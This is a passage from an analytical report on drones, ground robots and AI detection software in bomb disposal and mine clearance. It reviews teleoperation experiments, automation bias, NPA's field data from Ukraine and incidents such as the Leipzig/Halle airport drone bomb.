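In January 2024, the US Air Force's disposal robots still relied on two-dimensional cameras and could not measure depth, according to *New system seeks to upgrade explosive ordnance disposal robots, aid technicians* (Dunn, 2024). An operator looking at a flat image can see that a gripper is lined up with a bag's handle, but it is hard to tell whether the gripper is 2 cm or 10 cm in front of the handle. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people controlled a robot 10,000 km away with a delay of about a second, and two participants said that difficulty judging depth weakened their sense of control.

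The Air Force prototype that Dunn describes uses infrared sensors and LED lights to give a better sense of depth, but he reports no test results for it. Stereoscopic displays, which show each eye a slightly different picture, often help people handle objects remotely, but *Evaluation of Immersive Teleoperation Systems using Standardized Tasks and Measurements* (2020) mentions simulator sickness as one drawback. More immersive equipment isn't always better. In *Scaling Robotic Displays*, trainee US Army officers drove a robot faster and with fewer errors using a handheld screen than using a helmet-mounted display.

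Pomranky, Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evaluation of Computer-Aided Tele-operation (CATO) and Computer-Aided Robotic Manipulation (CARMAN) Technology*, tested the effect of a wider view. Twelve civilians aged 18 to 25 drove a TALON, a tracked robot that many disposal teams use, around an outdoor course they could see only on a screen. A camera raised above and behind the robot cut collisions by 55% and time on the obstacle section by 18%. Drawing the robot's predicted path over the normal picture cut collisions by 44% and deviation from a painted line by 35%.

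The researchers planned to test a drone that would follow the robot and film it from above and behind, but dropped the test because of technical problems. The results for the raised camera suggest that the drone would have helped, as long as it flew itself. If the operator had to steer both machines, the distraction might outweigh the benefit of the extra view.

Pomranky and colleagues also noticed that drivers generally kept a constant speed even when they had trouble following the line. Chen's volunteers did slow down when commands arrived late, so people compensate for some problems but not others. Programming the drone to limit its speed near the explosive device would be more dependable than relying on the operator to slow down.

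### When software takes over part of the movement

In a second experiment by Pomranky and colleagues, the same volunteers used the robot's arm to touch 20 targets on a board. With the standard controls, they moved each joint separately. When they could steer the gripper directly with a joystick, accidental contacts fell by 80%, task time by 35% and their workload ratings by 25%.

Another aid let the volunteers click on a target in the video to send the arm to roughly the right place. This cut accidental contacts by 43% but took 35% longer than the standard controls. The researchers suspect it was slower because the volunteers had to switch back to manual control for the last part of the movement. On a disposal drone, a similar handover would happen just as the tool reached the device.

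On the obstacle section, driving by clicking on a series of points took almost three times as long as ordinary steering and did not reduce collisions. The researchers had not designed the course for this method, which is meant for driving in a straight line while the operator does something else. The result therefore illustrates the risk of using automation for the wrong task, but it provides little evidence about automatic driving in general.

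The volunteers were not bomb technicians, and people with years of practice on the standard controls might gain less. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, tested 12 experts. Six, including three professional technicians, had expertise in bomb disposal, and the other six had operated robots for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a disaster-response competition.

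Each expert spent two days with a two-armed robot that they could see only on a screen. They moved a cylinder into a container, held a box steady while pulling a cylinder out of it, and opened a cabinet to press a button inside. The study compared four ways of controlling the robot over 288 runs:

| Method of control | Completion time | Handling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a scaled copy of the robot's arms, with camera views | Shortest on average for most tasks | More collisions than with proposed movements |
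| The same, with an added 3D view | Longer than without the 3D view | No significant improvement |
| Setting each hand's goal on a screen | Longest | More collisions than with proposed movements |
| Approving movements that the robot proposes | No significant difference from moving the copy | Fewest collisions |

In the last method, the robot had learned the steps of each task in advance. It showed its next movement as an animation. The operator could replay the animation before approving the movement or setting a different one by hand. Operators reported a lower workload with this method than with any other. The bomb-disposal experts were slower than the other group at setting goals on a screen, but the difference disappeared when the robot proposed the movements.

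Operators called the 3D view very informative, but they worked more slowly with it, probably because they had to adjust the view while moving the arms. Extra information about a device can therefore slow operators down when a drone has little battery to spare.

Workload also matters because disposal operators have to talk to sentries and decide what to do next as well as steer. *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* measured spare attention by giving 11 people, eight of them first responders, a second task while they operated a robot. The number of second tasks they completed varied with the interface, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The share they got right did not detectably change.

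The results of Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues are encouraging for supervised autonomy, but the experiment used a task the robot could already perform. Its method can handle objects in new positions only if the sequence of steps stays the same, and there is no guarantee of that with an IED. The experiment showed that good proposals help, but it included no deliberately bad ones, so it did not test how many of those an expert would approve.

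### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias can take two forms. An analyst may accept a wrong flag, for instance by marking a stone as a mine because the software drew a box around it. The analyst may also overlook a mine because the software didn't draw one, which is the worse mistake in mine survey.

Too many false alarms cause the opposite fault. In the earlier example of a field with 20 munitions, the software flagged 18 of them and about 100 empty squares. An analyst who has just dismissed a dozen stones has good reason to expect another, and may dismiss the next box without looking at it properly. Raising the software's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the software would miss more mines, and each remaining box would seem more trustworthy, which may encourage the first fault.

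Airport security screeners, like survey analysts, search large numbers of pictures for something rare. In laboratory searches of this kind, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. This probably applies to survey analysts too, but the size of the effect may differ, because a screener has a few seconds per bag and a queue of passengers, while an analyst can zoom in and come back to a picture the next day.

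Airports also insert artificial pictures of weapons among the images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A clearance organisation could do the same with pictures of mines, but it would have to remove them from the results before these reached a field team. The artificial mines would also have to be as hard to see as real ones, or the analysts' scores would overstate how well they find real mines.

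### Why the order of checking matters

Suppose the AI misses 10% of munitions and a person searching alone misses 20%. How many the two miss together depends on how the team combines them. For 1,000 munitions:

| Arrangement | Munitions missed |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 |
| AI alone | 100 |
| Both search every picture independently, and the team keeps everything either finds | 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 |
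| Person sees only what the AI flagged, and wrongly rejects 5% of the true flags | 100 + 0.05 × 900 = 145 |

When a person reviews only the AI's flags, the team misses 14.5% of the munitions, more than the AI would miss alone. The reviewer can remove correct flags but can't add munitions the AI missed, so this kind of oversight can never raise the detection rate.

Analyst review reduces false alarms. If an analyst checking the field with 20 munitions dismissed 90 of the 100 false alarms, a clearance team would have about 27 squares to inspect instead of 118. On average, the analyst would also wrongly dismiss about one munition. That is acceptable if the team will search the other squares with metal detectors anyway, but not if it plans to declare them safe.

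The figure of 20 missed munitions is optimistic because it assumes that the AI and the person tend to miss different objects. Leaves that hide a mine from the software probably hide it from the person too. If the person overlooked 60 of the 100 munitions that the AI missed, the two together would miss 60, which is still fewer than either would miss alone.

An independent search is also slow. At three minutes per picture, the human review time quoted for Safe Pro's software, a person needs 50 hours to search 1,000 pictures, so the AI saves no reviewing time. As a compromise, the person could check all the flags but search only the pictures where the software is known to be weak, such as those with dense bushes. If 200 such pictures contained half of the munitions the AI missed, ten hours of searching would find about 40 of those 50 and reduce the total missed from 145 to 105. If the person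 were also not allowed to dismiss flags based on the picture alone, the total would fall to 60.

The operator should search the image before the AI's boxes appear, because the boxes draw attention away from the rest of the picture. The operator's own search also matters more on unfamiliar ground. The best detector that Lekhak and colleagues tested on American images missed 32.5% of the mines. At that rate, independent searches by the operator and the detector would together miss 65 munitions in 1,000, while an operator who checked only the detector's flags would miss about 359.

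### How long a reviewer has to keep looking

A reviewer's answers can also improve the search while it is under way. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci, 2026) tested this on the hyperspectral scene with seven butterfly mines. The software started with a spectral signature of the mine measured on the ground and proposed the six places in the image that matched it best. After each round of checking, it recalculated the signature from the confirmed mines and proposed six more places.

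No people took part. A program checked each place against the known positions of the mines, so the "operator" never got tired or made a mistake. Even so, the effort varied enormously between detection methods:

| Method | Places checked before the first mine was confirmed | Five mines | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| CEM | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Matched filter | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| SAM | 1 | 9 | 2,897 |
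| SAM, mean-centred | 3 | 136 | 4,558 |

(The counts include the place where the mine was found.)

SAM would have given a real operator a false sense of success. It found six mines within the first 36 places, then none for more than 2,800. At ten seconds per place, reaching the seventh and last mine would take about eight hours, and an operator in the field would not know it was there. The matched filter found all seven in 38 checks, but its first two rounds contained no mines, so an impatient operator might have given up on it.

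Lekhak and colleagues recommend that reviewers stop after a fixed number of inspections, when scores fall below a set level, or after a long enough run without a find. These rules limit the reviewer's work but don't show that the remaining ground is clear, and any practical version of them would probably have left SAM's last mine in the field.

Reviewer feedback did not always help. When the signature came from confirmed mines, average precision rose from 0.15 to 0.31 for ACE but fell from 0.13 to 0.01 for ordinary SAM. A real reviewer would sometimes confirm a stone by mistake, and its colour would then become part of the signature. ACE looks like the best choice here, but a single scene with seven mines is too little evidence to be sure.

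### Approving a fast physical act

An operator whose drone is holding a tool next to a device has much less time than an analyst, who can set aside a picture they are unsure about. The operator's approval is only useful if it is based on a current view of the scene. Before approving a shot, the operator needs to see the device, where the tool is pointing and what lies behind the target, and needs confirmation that the cordon is still empty. A preview of the next movement, as in the experiment by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, would also help, but their robot could wait while the operator replayed the animation, and a hovering drone can't wait for long.

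The time needed to stop an approach is the sum of several delays:

stopping time = age of the picture + operator's reaction + delay of the command + time to halt

Suppose the picture is 0.2 seconds old, the operator takes 1 second to notice a problem and press the stop button, the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the drone takes 0.3 seconds to halt. In those 1.7 seconds, the drone travels up to about 10 cm at 6 cm/s, or up to 1.7 m at 1 m/s. An operator can therefore supervise a slow approach, as long as the drone pauses well short of the device and waits for approval to continue. At 1 m/s, a stop button gives little protection over the last metre.

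An operator cannot stop a disruptor shot once it has been fired. A countdown between approval and firing would give the operator time to cancel, but the drone could drift or someone could enter the cordon during those seconds. The approval should therefore lapse if the drone moves more than a set distance or the video freezes, so that the operator has to check the scene again.

Stopping can be dangerous, because a drone that halts above a device keeps blowing air at it. If the gripper has already closed, opening it may drop the device and keeping it closed may drag it. Many drones fly back to their starting point when they lose the radio link. This is sensible for a camera drone, but a drone carrying an IED would bring it to the team. The team has to choose a safe response for each stage of the mission in advance. Before contact, the drone might climb away slowly. Once it has a device in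 the gripper, it might continue to a disposal site that the operator has already approved.

### How much autonomy to allow

The case for more autonomy is strongest for movement, which doesn't require the software to decide what to do with a bomb. Software on the drone can react to a gust or a change in contact force much sooner than a person on a delayed link, and Chen's results suggest that people steer measurably worse at delays of around 300 ms. Pomranky's volunteers made far fewer accidental contacts when they no longer had to control each joint. The experts in Pérez-D'Arpino's study also had fewer collisions and a lighter workload when the robot planned the movements.

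Autonomy saves time in searching pictures, where software is hundreds of times faster than a person, but the evidence that it saves time in handling objects is weaker. Operators took about as long to approve the robot's proposals as to control it directly, and two of the aids Pomranky tested slowed the work. A bomb squad would gain mainly in accuracy, which probably matters more to it than speed unless a timer is running.

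If jamming or a thick wall cuts the link to the operator, an autonomous drone could in principle finish the job, but nobody could call it back if the device turned out to differ from the one in the pictures. It makes sense to let the drone avoid obstacles and retreat by itself, since the operator can approve that plan before take-off. Firing or cutting without a link would save a second flight but would remove the last chance to notice a mistake, so it could be justified only if waiting were clearly more dangerous.

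The main argument for keeping decisions with the operator is that an IED's builder may have wanted to mislead whoever came to deal with it. Software trained on known objects is weakest in that situation, and the drop in detection rates between Italy and the United States suggests that it struggles with unfamiliar conditions even when looking for ordinary mines. The operator can also consider information that isn't in the image, such as a witness's remark that the bag was heavy. However, none of these experiments compared a person's decisions about an unknown device with a machine's, so the case for human judgment here depends on reasoning about what software lacks and would need retesting as the software improves.

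It would be better to let the software handle steering, balance and obstacle avoidance, and to ask the operator for approval only before the drone touches, lifts, cuts or fires at something. The operator would then have few enough decisions to give each one proper attention. If the operator had to approve everything, and the first thirty-nine of a mission's forty requests were harmless, they might approve the fortieth out of habit, even if it was the one that fired the disruptor.

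## What live operations have shown

Mine-clearance teams in Ukraine already divide the search of drone photographs between software and people. At Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a survey team uploads its pictures to a web service, which marks every point where it detects a possible munition. A staff member then labels each point as confirmed, suspect or removed, and the team uses the confirmed points to draw the boundary of the hazardous area. NPA introduced this method in December 2023, according to its own study, *AI and Non-Technical Survey* by Kyaw Lin Htut. Before that, staff searched every picture and marked everything by hand.

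By October 2025, NPA had run more than a million images from 750 survey tasks through SpotlightAI, software sold by Safe Pro. It had detected 17,625 points that NPA counts as confirmed evidence. The software also marks suspicious items other than mines, and two flights over the same field can record the same shell twice, so this total is not a count of mines.

The HALO Trust, a clearance charity with 1,350 Ukrainian staff, also uses AI to analyse drone pictures. The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*, a Reuters report, gives an accuracy of around 70% without saying what accuracy means. The software misses about three munitions in ten if the figure is a detection rate, but if it is precision, about three flags in ten are false and the number of misses is unknown. HALO's research head says in HALO Trust's *pioneering innovative technology* that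 the software recognises mines in a fraction of the time a person needs. That press release, which accompanied the launch of a fund to pay for such technology, gives no error rate.

Ukraine's state services are not as far along. In May 2026 the defence ministry's demining units were learning to fly drones with magnetometers, according to *Demining from air* (2026). The State Emergency Service flies drones but cannot yet use AI to analyse the pictures, according to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate. Rezultate spectaculose*, which cites a Guardian report of October 2026.

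Training images from Ukraine are becoming available. UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025) describes a two-day competition in Kyiv where about 50 people worked with some 30,000 images that HALO and the Ukrainian group UADamage had taken in the field. Training on images of Ukrainian soil and vegetation should reduce domain shift, but measuring the reduction would require a test on fields outside the training set.

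### Land imaged, surveyed and cleared

Claims about speed often mix up different kinds of progress. A drone can image a field in an hour without anyone deciding whether it is safe. A survey team decides which parts are hazardous, usually within hours or days. Full clearance of a hazardous area can take months or years. NPA's totals show how much the areas differ:

| NPA in Ukraine | Area |
|---|---|
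| Covered by survey teams, 2022–2025 | Over 1,100 km² |
| Mapped with SpotlightAI by October 2025 | Over 66 km² |
| Identified as hazardous, 2022–2025 | Over 51 km² |
| Hazardous land released by March 2026 | Nearly 24 km² |

"Released" means that NPA has declared the land safe after clearing it or ruling out the danger through further survey. Its teams removed nearly 1,300 mines and more than 2,100 other munitions from that land, about one item per 7,000 m². That is close to the density of the sparse area in UNDP's 2024 trial.

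NPA also attributes 52.5 km² of confirmed hazardous land to surveys with SpotlightAI, about as much as NPA identified by all methods in four years. Some of that land was probably counted twice. Htut notes that a clearance team may run an area through the software again before starting work, and that the software's total for September 2024 exceeded the total area of hazardous land NPA's surveys had identified that month.

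National figures need to be read with the same care. In April 2026 Ukraine's prime minister said the country had returned 40,700 km² of land to use since the start of the full-scale invasion, as UNN's *This year, Ukraine plans to demine almost 10,000 more hectares* reports. Contractors had cleared 151 km² of farmland under the state's compensation programme, less than 0.4% of that total. Other organisations also cleared land, but surveyors presumably found no evidence of explosives on most of the 40,700 km².

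Reports on how much land Ukraine cleared in 2025 use "cleared" in different senses. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s demining just got smarter* (2026) reports that the security and defence forces surveyed more than 490 km² of farmland that year and cleared 367 km². Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), an independent annual assessment, gives two other official figures for the same year, 128 km² from a treaty report and 886 km² from a government statement. The larger figure includes some work on critical infrastructure, and the smaller may also cover other organisations. The area cleared per deminer would therefore vary widely depending on which of the three figures was used.

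Mine Action Review's figures show that Ukraine relies heavily on surveys to release land with suspected or confirmed cluster munitions. In 2025 it released 98.4 km² through non-technical survey and 11 km² through technical survey, a closer investigation on the ground. International clearance organisations cleared a further 4.2 km². Ukraine therefore declared about 87% of the released land safe without searching the soil.

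The area released by non-technical survey was more than 14 times the 2024 figure, which covered land with munitions of every kind. Mine Action Review attributes the increase to revised national guidelines and to authorities' greater willingness to accept decisions to release land this way, not to drones. It does list drones, along with more staff and machines, among the reasons clearance and technical survey grew.

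### One team with AI and one without

In November 2025, Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) reported that teams with the AI in the NPA study were over 800% more productive and surveyed 300% faster, at about half the labour cost per hectare. NPA's adviser called the findings preliminary, and the full report, published in 2026, gives much smaller gains.

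Its main comparison ran from 1 August to 8 September 2025. By then, all of NPA's survey teams in Ukraine were using AI, so NPA withheld it from one team and compared that team with another. Both worked in the same region, in villages that NPA assigned at random:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total working time | 323.5 person-hours | 326 person-hours |
| Villages covered | 11 | 4 |
| Land covered | 109 ha | 80 ha |
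| Time spent flying | 13.5 person-hours | 27 person-hours |
| Time spent analysing pictures | 44.5 person-hours | 46 person-hours |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2, totalling 1.9 ha | 2, totalling 3.9 ha |
| Munitions identified on disposal callouts | 23 | 31 |

The AI team identified 2.08 times as much hazardous land per person-hour as the other team. However, it covered 27% less land per person-hour, and each team spent about 160 person-hours per hazardous area. Htut therefore concludes that AI improved efficiency but not speed.

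Even the gain in efficiency is uncertain, because it is based on only two hazardous areas per team, so one large minefield in one team's area could account for the whole difference. The AI team also flew for twice as long, which might have revealed more munitions however the images were analysed. The team without AI spent 123.5 person-hours on "other activities", compared with 78 for the AI team. Excluding those hours reduces the AI team's advantage from 2.08 to about 1.7.

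The flying and analysis times do fit the idea that AI speeds up the review of pictures. The AI team spent 1.7 hours on analysis for each hour of flying, and the other team spent 3.3 hours. The comparison is only rough, though, because Htut does not report how many pictures each team took.

Htut also calls the AI team 2.85 times more accurate, because it classified 4.88% of its village land as hazardous and the other team classified only 1.71%. This measure is hard to defend, because a team would also score higher if its villages were more heavily mined or if it drew its boundaries too wide. NPA itself wants tighter boundaries, so that clearance teams don't spend months on safe ground. A real test of accuracy would compare both teams' maps of the same villages with what clearance teams dug up there.

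In the year from March 2024, NPA used SpotlightAI at 13.4% of its survey sites, but these sites accounted for 76.4% of the hazardous land it identified. Surveyors have little reason to photograph a village where neither residents nor records indicate danger, so they probably used the software mostly where they already expected to find hazardous land. Any double counting would raise the share further. NPA is therefore right not to claim that the software caused the difference.

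### Three hectares a day

In August 2026, Bari Murtazin, who leads a demining project, made an even more dramatic claim to the Russian state news service Vesti. He said one sapper can cover only 50 m² of minefield a day, while a two-person crew using his technology can cover three hectares, which is 600 times as much land, or 300 times as much per person.

But Murtazin is comparing two different jobs. His crew examines land from a safe area with drones or ground robots and does not remove the mines. The 50 m² figure is for ground that a sapper has worked through by hand.

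Three hectares a day is an ordinary speed for survey but would be extremely fast for clearance. NPA's team, working without AI, covered about 5.4 hectares per eight-hour day for two people, including travel and paperwork, although it did not photograph every square metre. Contractors in Ukraine's compensation programme took two years to clear just over 20,000 hectares, according to UA.News' *More than 20,000 hectares of farmland have been cleared of mines*. At three hectares a day and 250 working days a year, 14 of Murtazin's two-person crews could have cleared the same area in that time.

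Murtazin says his team took more than 1,000 photographs of each type of object to train the network. His technical director adds that a magnetometer on a ground robot can find fully buried mines, though it wouldn't help with plastic ones. Neither man gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so even the surveying claim doesn't show how many mines the crew leaves off its map.

Clearance contract prices offer a rough check on claims that AI has transformed the whole process. If contractors could clear land several times faster, competition should eventually make clearing a hectare much cheaper. The average price over the two years of Ukraine's demining programme was about 61,000 hryvnias per hectare. It was about 63,000 for the 388 hectares completed in April 2026, calculated from the totals in Odessa Journal's *Ukraine’s demining programme cleared 388 hectares in April 2026* (2026), and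 about 53,000 for the 51 hectares completed in September. These figures show no collapse in price, but some contractors may not use AI, and the September figure covers too little land to prove much.

### How a survey changes the clearance that follows

Better surveys help mainly by reducing the ground people have to clear. Ukrainian surveyors classify an area as "confirmed" if they have direct evidence, such as a visible mine, and as "suspected" if they have only indirect evidence, such as a trench line or a second-hand account. Suspected areas are usually much larger, because surveyors add a safety margin when they don't know where the danger is. With a drone picture of the mines themselves, surveyors can replace a large, vaguely defined area with a smaller one.

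Suppose residents suspect that a 10-hectare field is mined, and drone pictures show a row of mines along one edge. The team marks 2 hectares around the row as hazardous. At Murtazin's 50 m² a day, one sapper would need 2,000 working days to clear the whole field but only 400 to clear the marked part. Compared with the 1,600 days saved, the difference between a one-day survey and a five-day survey is small.

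That whole saving depends on the other 8 hectares being safe. A lack of AI flags there is weak evidence on its own, since the camera may have missed a mine under grass. Ukraine's standards already apply similar caution to ploughed land. According to Mine Action Review, surveyors cannot cancel a plot's hazardous status just because someone is farming it.

Survey maps also influence which fields teams clear first. Since December 2025 the government has had a digital platform, GRIT, that gives priority to plots that would bring large benefits and are relatively easy to clear. It scores each plot using satellite images, land registries and data from clearance organisations, so a careless survey map can distort the ranking. Mine Action Review reports a concern that some new hazardous areas follow property boundaries exactly, which suggests that someone drew them at a desk.

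Better detection cannot remove every delay. Clearance organisations that are not certified to dispose of explosives have to leave the munitions they find to the army or another state service, and work at a site sometimes stops until a disposal team arrives. If drones find more munitions but the number of disposal teams stays the same, the queue for disposal gets longer.

Restricted access near the front line also limits the evidence from Ukraine. Non-governmental organisations are not allowed to survey or clear within 20 km of the front, and officials have advised them verbally to stay at least 30 km away because of attack drones. Most of the contamination lies close to the front, so results from further back may not apply to the most heavily mined land, where fresh munitions keep arriving and jamming can cut a drone's radio link. According to Adevărul, HALO has already lost several drones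 this way.

### The bomb on the third floor

Published accounts of drones at individual bomb-disposal tasks are much rarer than survey figures. One of the few, in the GICHD guide, describes a damaged hospital where a drone inspected a device in a third-floor doorway that ground robots could not reach. The guide includes photographs of the debris and of the drone at work.

The case is good evidence that drones can improve access. A team with only a ground robot would have had to send someone upstairs for the first look, and that person would have known nothing about the device or the state of the floor. This benefit requires only a pilot and a camera, with no detection software. GICHD says staff can learn to operate modern drones with very little training, though flying close to a doorway in a ruined building is probably harder than flying over a field.

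The case is weak evidence of reliability. GICHD does not give the place, date or length of the flight, or say whether the device was what the operator had concluded from the video. The example appears in a chapter that recommends drones, so GICHD had good reason to pick a flight that went well. It does not show how many flights ended because the drone lost its signal or a propeller hit a wall.

### The armed drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport

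On the night of 4 to 5 August 2026, an employee of Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany found a drone with an explosive device near a Ukrainian Antonov cargo aircraft. According to DW's *Germany* (2026), the aircraft was reportedly loaded with munitions on their way from France to Ukraine. The airport closed both runways. According to AP's *Drone with an explosive device found at a German airport* (2026), police sent a ground robot to the object. Meanwhile, a second flying object struck and slightly damaged a cargo plane that had broken off its landing.

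Accounts differ on what happened to the bomb. In the statement AP relays, police and prosecutors say only that police removed the detonator. DW says federal police used the robot to defuse the device, but also cites German media reports that the detonator had already broken off, preventing an explosion. *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport*, an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW, says the device most likely failed because of a faulty detonator. *Drone Armed With Explosives Prompts German Airport Shutdown* (2026), from the security professionals' association ASIS International, says the robot removed the detonator and officials then carried out a controlled explosion. It cites AP for the explosion, but the AP report quoted here does not mention one.

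Some of these versions are compatible. The detonator could have broken loose from the charge but remained beside it, so police still had to remove it. "Faulty" may be a loose description of the same damage. Police could also have blown up the remaining material after making the device safe. But the detonator's condition affects what the case proves about the robot, because removing a detonator that has already come loose is easier than separating one from a working bomb. DW describes the reports about the detonator's condition as unconfirmed.

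None of the accounts explains why police chose a ground robot, but it was a sensible choice. The device lay on flat ground with no stairs or rubble in the way, so a drone's ability to fly over obstacles would have been of little use. A robot could stop beside the device and hold its arm still for as long as the operator needed. A hovering drone would have blown air over a damaged device next to an aircraft full of munitions. It would also have put another drone in the air while the authorities were looking for the remains of a second drone.

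Police may also have used the machine they owned and had trained with. A camera drone could have searched the rest of the airfield for more devices, but there is no mention of one in the accounts. It is also unclear from the accounts how much the robot did by itself. The case supports using ground robots for physical work on open, level ground, but provides no evidence about AI.

### The knife in Sacramento

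In June 2026 a police drone in California took physical action close to a person, though without explosives. A tactical team from the Sacramento County Sheriff's Office had surrounded the house of a man who had been seen earlier with a firearm. One drone found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife in his outstretched hand. He did not answer the negotiators. An officer wearing a video headset then flew in a second small drone with a strong magnet hanging from a cable. The magnet caught the blade, and the drone pulled the knife from his hand and carried it out of the garage.

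*Policija malenim dronom s magnetom razoružala osumnjičenika*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, describes a video released by the sheriff's office of a small drone disarming a suspect with a magnet. The office said this was the first time a drone had disarmed someone in the United States. But the man lay face down and did not move. Vic Moss, who heads a trade association for drone operators, congratulated the team but joked that a marshmallow could have disarmed him. The sheriff said that the man had probably overdosed after first speaking to the police, and that the flight may have saved a life and spared officers from using force.

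The flight shows that a skilled pilot can pick up a small steel object indoors, beside a person, with a simple tool. The cable kept the propellers away from the man, and because a magnet held the knife, the pilot did not have to close a gripper at the right moment. The flight used two drones, and a bomb disposal team could likewise use one to watch while the other worked.

Very little else applies to explosives. A missed grab at a knife usually means another attempt, but a swinging weight that knocks or drags an IED could set it off. An alert person might also have grabbed the cable or struck the drone. The officer flew the drone by hand throughout, so the flight demonstrates piloting skill but provides no evidence about autonomy. If the man had overdosed, the time spent setting up the flight also mattered, because medics could not treat him until officers considered him harmless.

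### Why successes appear first

A sheriff's office that films a successful flight can publish the video the same month. If the magnet had hit the man in the face, the footage might have appeared much later, perhaps only in court. Companies such as Safe Pro want customers and charities such as HALO want donors, so they too have more reason to publicise a quick detection than a slow week of false alarms. Their claims may be true, but the public hears about an unrepresentative share of the work.

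Payment can also encourage organisations to overstate contamination. Mine Action Review describes cases in which clearance organisations in Ukraine presented false photographs of munitions so that land would count as contaminated. Counts of finds therefore need independent checks, but Ukraine does not yet have enough inspectors for continuous monitoring. Drone pictures with coordinates and times could help inspectors, provided they receive the original files.

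An analyst sees within minutes that the software has flagged a stone, but nobody knows it has missed a mine until a clearance team digs the mine up or someone steps on it, possibly years later. By then the organisation may have updated the software several times, and may be unable to tell which version it used on the field or whether the mine was there on the day of the flight.

Comparison groups are also becoming harder to find. Once every team uses AI, as at NPA, an organisation has to take the software away from a team to measure its effect. That is easier to justify if the team's villages are checked again with the software afterwards. A Ukrainian official quoted by UNDP (2026) said that the effectiveness of new demining technology "must be proven in practice", and NPA has at least tried to do this with a small comparison.

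Clearance teams could produce better evidence without a new trial by recording, for every munition they remove from the surface, whether the earlier drone survey had flagged it. NPA's teams have removed about 3,400 mines and other munitions. If 1,000 of those had been visible from the air and the software had flagged 800, its detection rate would be 80%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. That estimate would be much more precise than any from a seeded drone trial in Ukraine.

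This record would still cover only land that surveyors had marked as hazardous. To find out what the software misses elsewhere, deminers would have to search a random sample of the land that surveys had declared safe. At 50 m² a day, one deminer would need 200 working days to search a hectare, and most of the hectares searched would contain no explosives.

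## Accident reports and the analysis of failure

Digging up a hectare takes 200 working days, so a clearance organisation is unlikely to do it on land it has already declared safe. Most of the explosives it misses therefore come to light only through accidents, and reports on those accidents are hard to get. Organisations sent many reports to the Database of Demining Accidents between 1995 and 2011 but have shared few since, according to *Accidents and field medical provision*. International standards require them to investigate any accident in which explosives harm a demining worker, a visitor or a local resident, and to share the results, but it isn't clear with whom.

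A country with few recorded accidents may still have had many. *DDAS records by country*, from the Database of Demining Accidents, gives the example of Croatia, where the police investigate demining accidents and keep their reports private. CISR's newer database excludes hearsay, which keeps it reliable but leaves very few military accidents in it. There appears to be no public report of a drone setting off a device during mine clearance, but because the records are so incomplete, this is weak evidence that it has never happened.

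The older records give some idea of where to look for causes. In a 2002 paper on the database, Smith concluded that deminers' own errors rarely caused accidents and that failures in the chain of control above them did so far more often.

### From failure to harm

Most of these accidents need two failures: something goes wrong, and then the safeguard against it fails too.

| Failure | How it can cause harm | Safeguard | How the safeguard can fail |
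|---|---|---|---|
| A search misses a device | People later walk, dig or build there | A second search with a different sensor | The team skips it because the first search found nothing |
| The team treats a harmless object as live | Long closures, needless damage, less patience with the next alarm | A closer look by drone or X-ray | The picture doesn't settle the matter |
| The team judges a live device inert | People carry or store it without protection | A second specialist's opinion | The second specialist relies on the first one's conclusion |
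| The drone crashes or touches the device | The device explodes, or wreckage covers it | A slow approach and a minimum distance | A gust pushes the drone past the limit |
| The drone loses its radio link or satellite position | It drifts away or flies over people | A preset response, such as landing | The response suits an open field but not a street |
| A tool acts at the wrong moment | Parts fly while people are close | A separate arming step after the cordon check | The crew walks forward after a misfire, and the tool then fires |
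| Someone is inside the cordon | The explosion injures them | Door-to-door checks, sentries, cameras | A resident refuses to leave or returns unseen |

Treating a harmless object as live is usually the least harmful of these mistakes. In Santa Monica, California, a woman told police that she had built a bomb. Officers closed streets for about four hours while specialists took her package apart and found no explosive, according to Canyon News' *SMPD Arrest Woman In Investigation Into Mysterious Package*. Police in Marysville, Washington, evacuated a court building and used a robot to blow up a bag containing a fake bomb, according to Route Fifty's *Watch a Police Robot Assist in Blowing Up a Hoax Bomb* (2016). A drone's camera would probably not have shortened either incident by much, since the outside of a bag or package rarely shows whether it contains explosives.

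### Explosions set off by ground robots

In September 2016 a police robot cut a wire on a device outside a railway station in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and the device exploded. The Independent's *New Jersey bomb* describes the cut as an attempt to defuse the device. Nobody was hurt, but the mayor judged from the noise that people nearby could have been severely injured, according to The Week's *Video shows robot accidentally detonating bomb in New Jersey*. CNNMoney (2016) reported that it was unclear whether the operator had made a mistake or the machine had malfunctioned.

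A similar accident happened in Fall River, Massachusetts, the following year. A robot was moving the cover of a container so that the bomb squad could see inside when the pipe-style device in it went off. Associated Press (2017) reported that the explosion slightly damaged a flat and a vehicle but injured no one. Even an inspection can therefore set off a device if it involves moving something.

In both cases the robot failed to prevent an explosion, but distance prevented injuries. A technician doing the same work by hand would have been next to the device. The technician might also have noticed something the camera did not show, so we can't tell from these two cases which method makes an explosion less likely.

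Robots can also be clumsy with objects that a person handles easily. *ROBOT COP scatters LIVE GRENADES in San Francisco STREET* (Page, 2011) describes a television report in which a remotely driven police robot dropped grenades on a street and then ran over them. None exploded. Page, a former British bomb-disposal operator, says that driving such a robot is harder than it looks, and that a British operator would be unlikely to use one for apparently unmodified grenades, which he considers routine work. An accident in Los Angeles 14 years later is a strong reason to be cautious about treating such work as routine.

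### A live grenade judged inert

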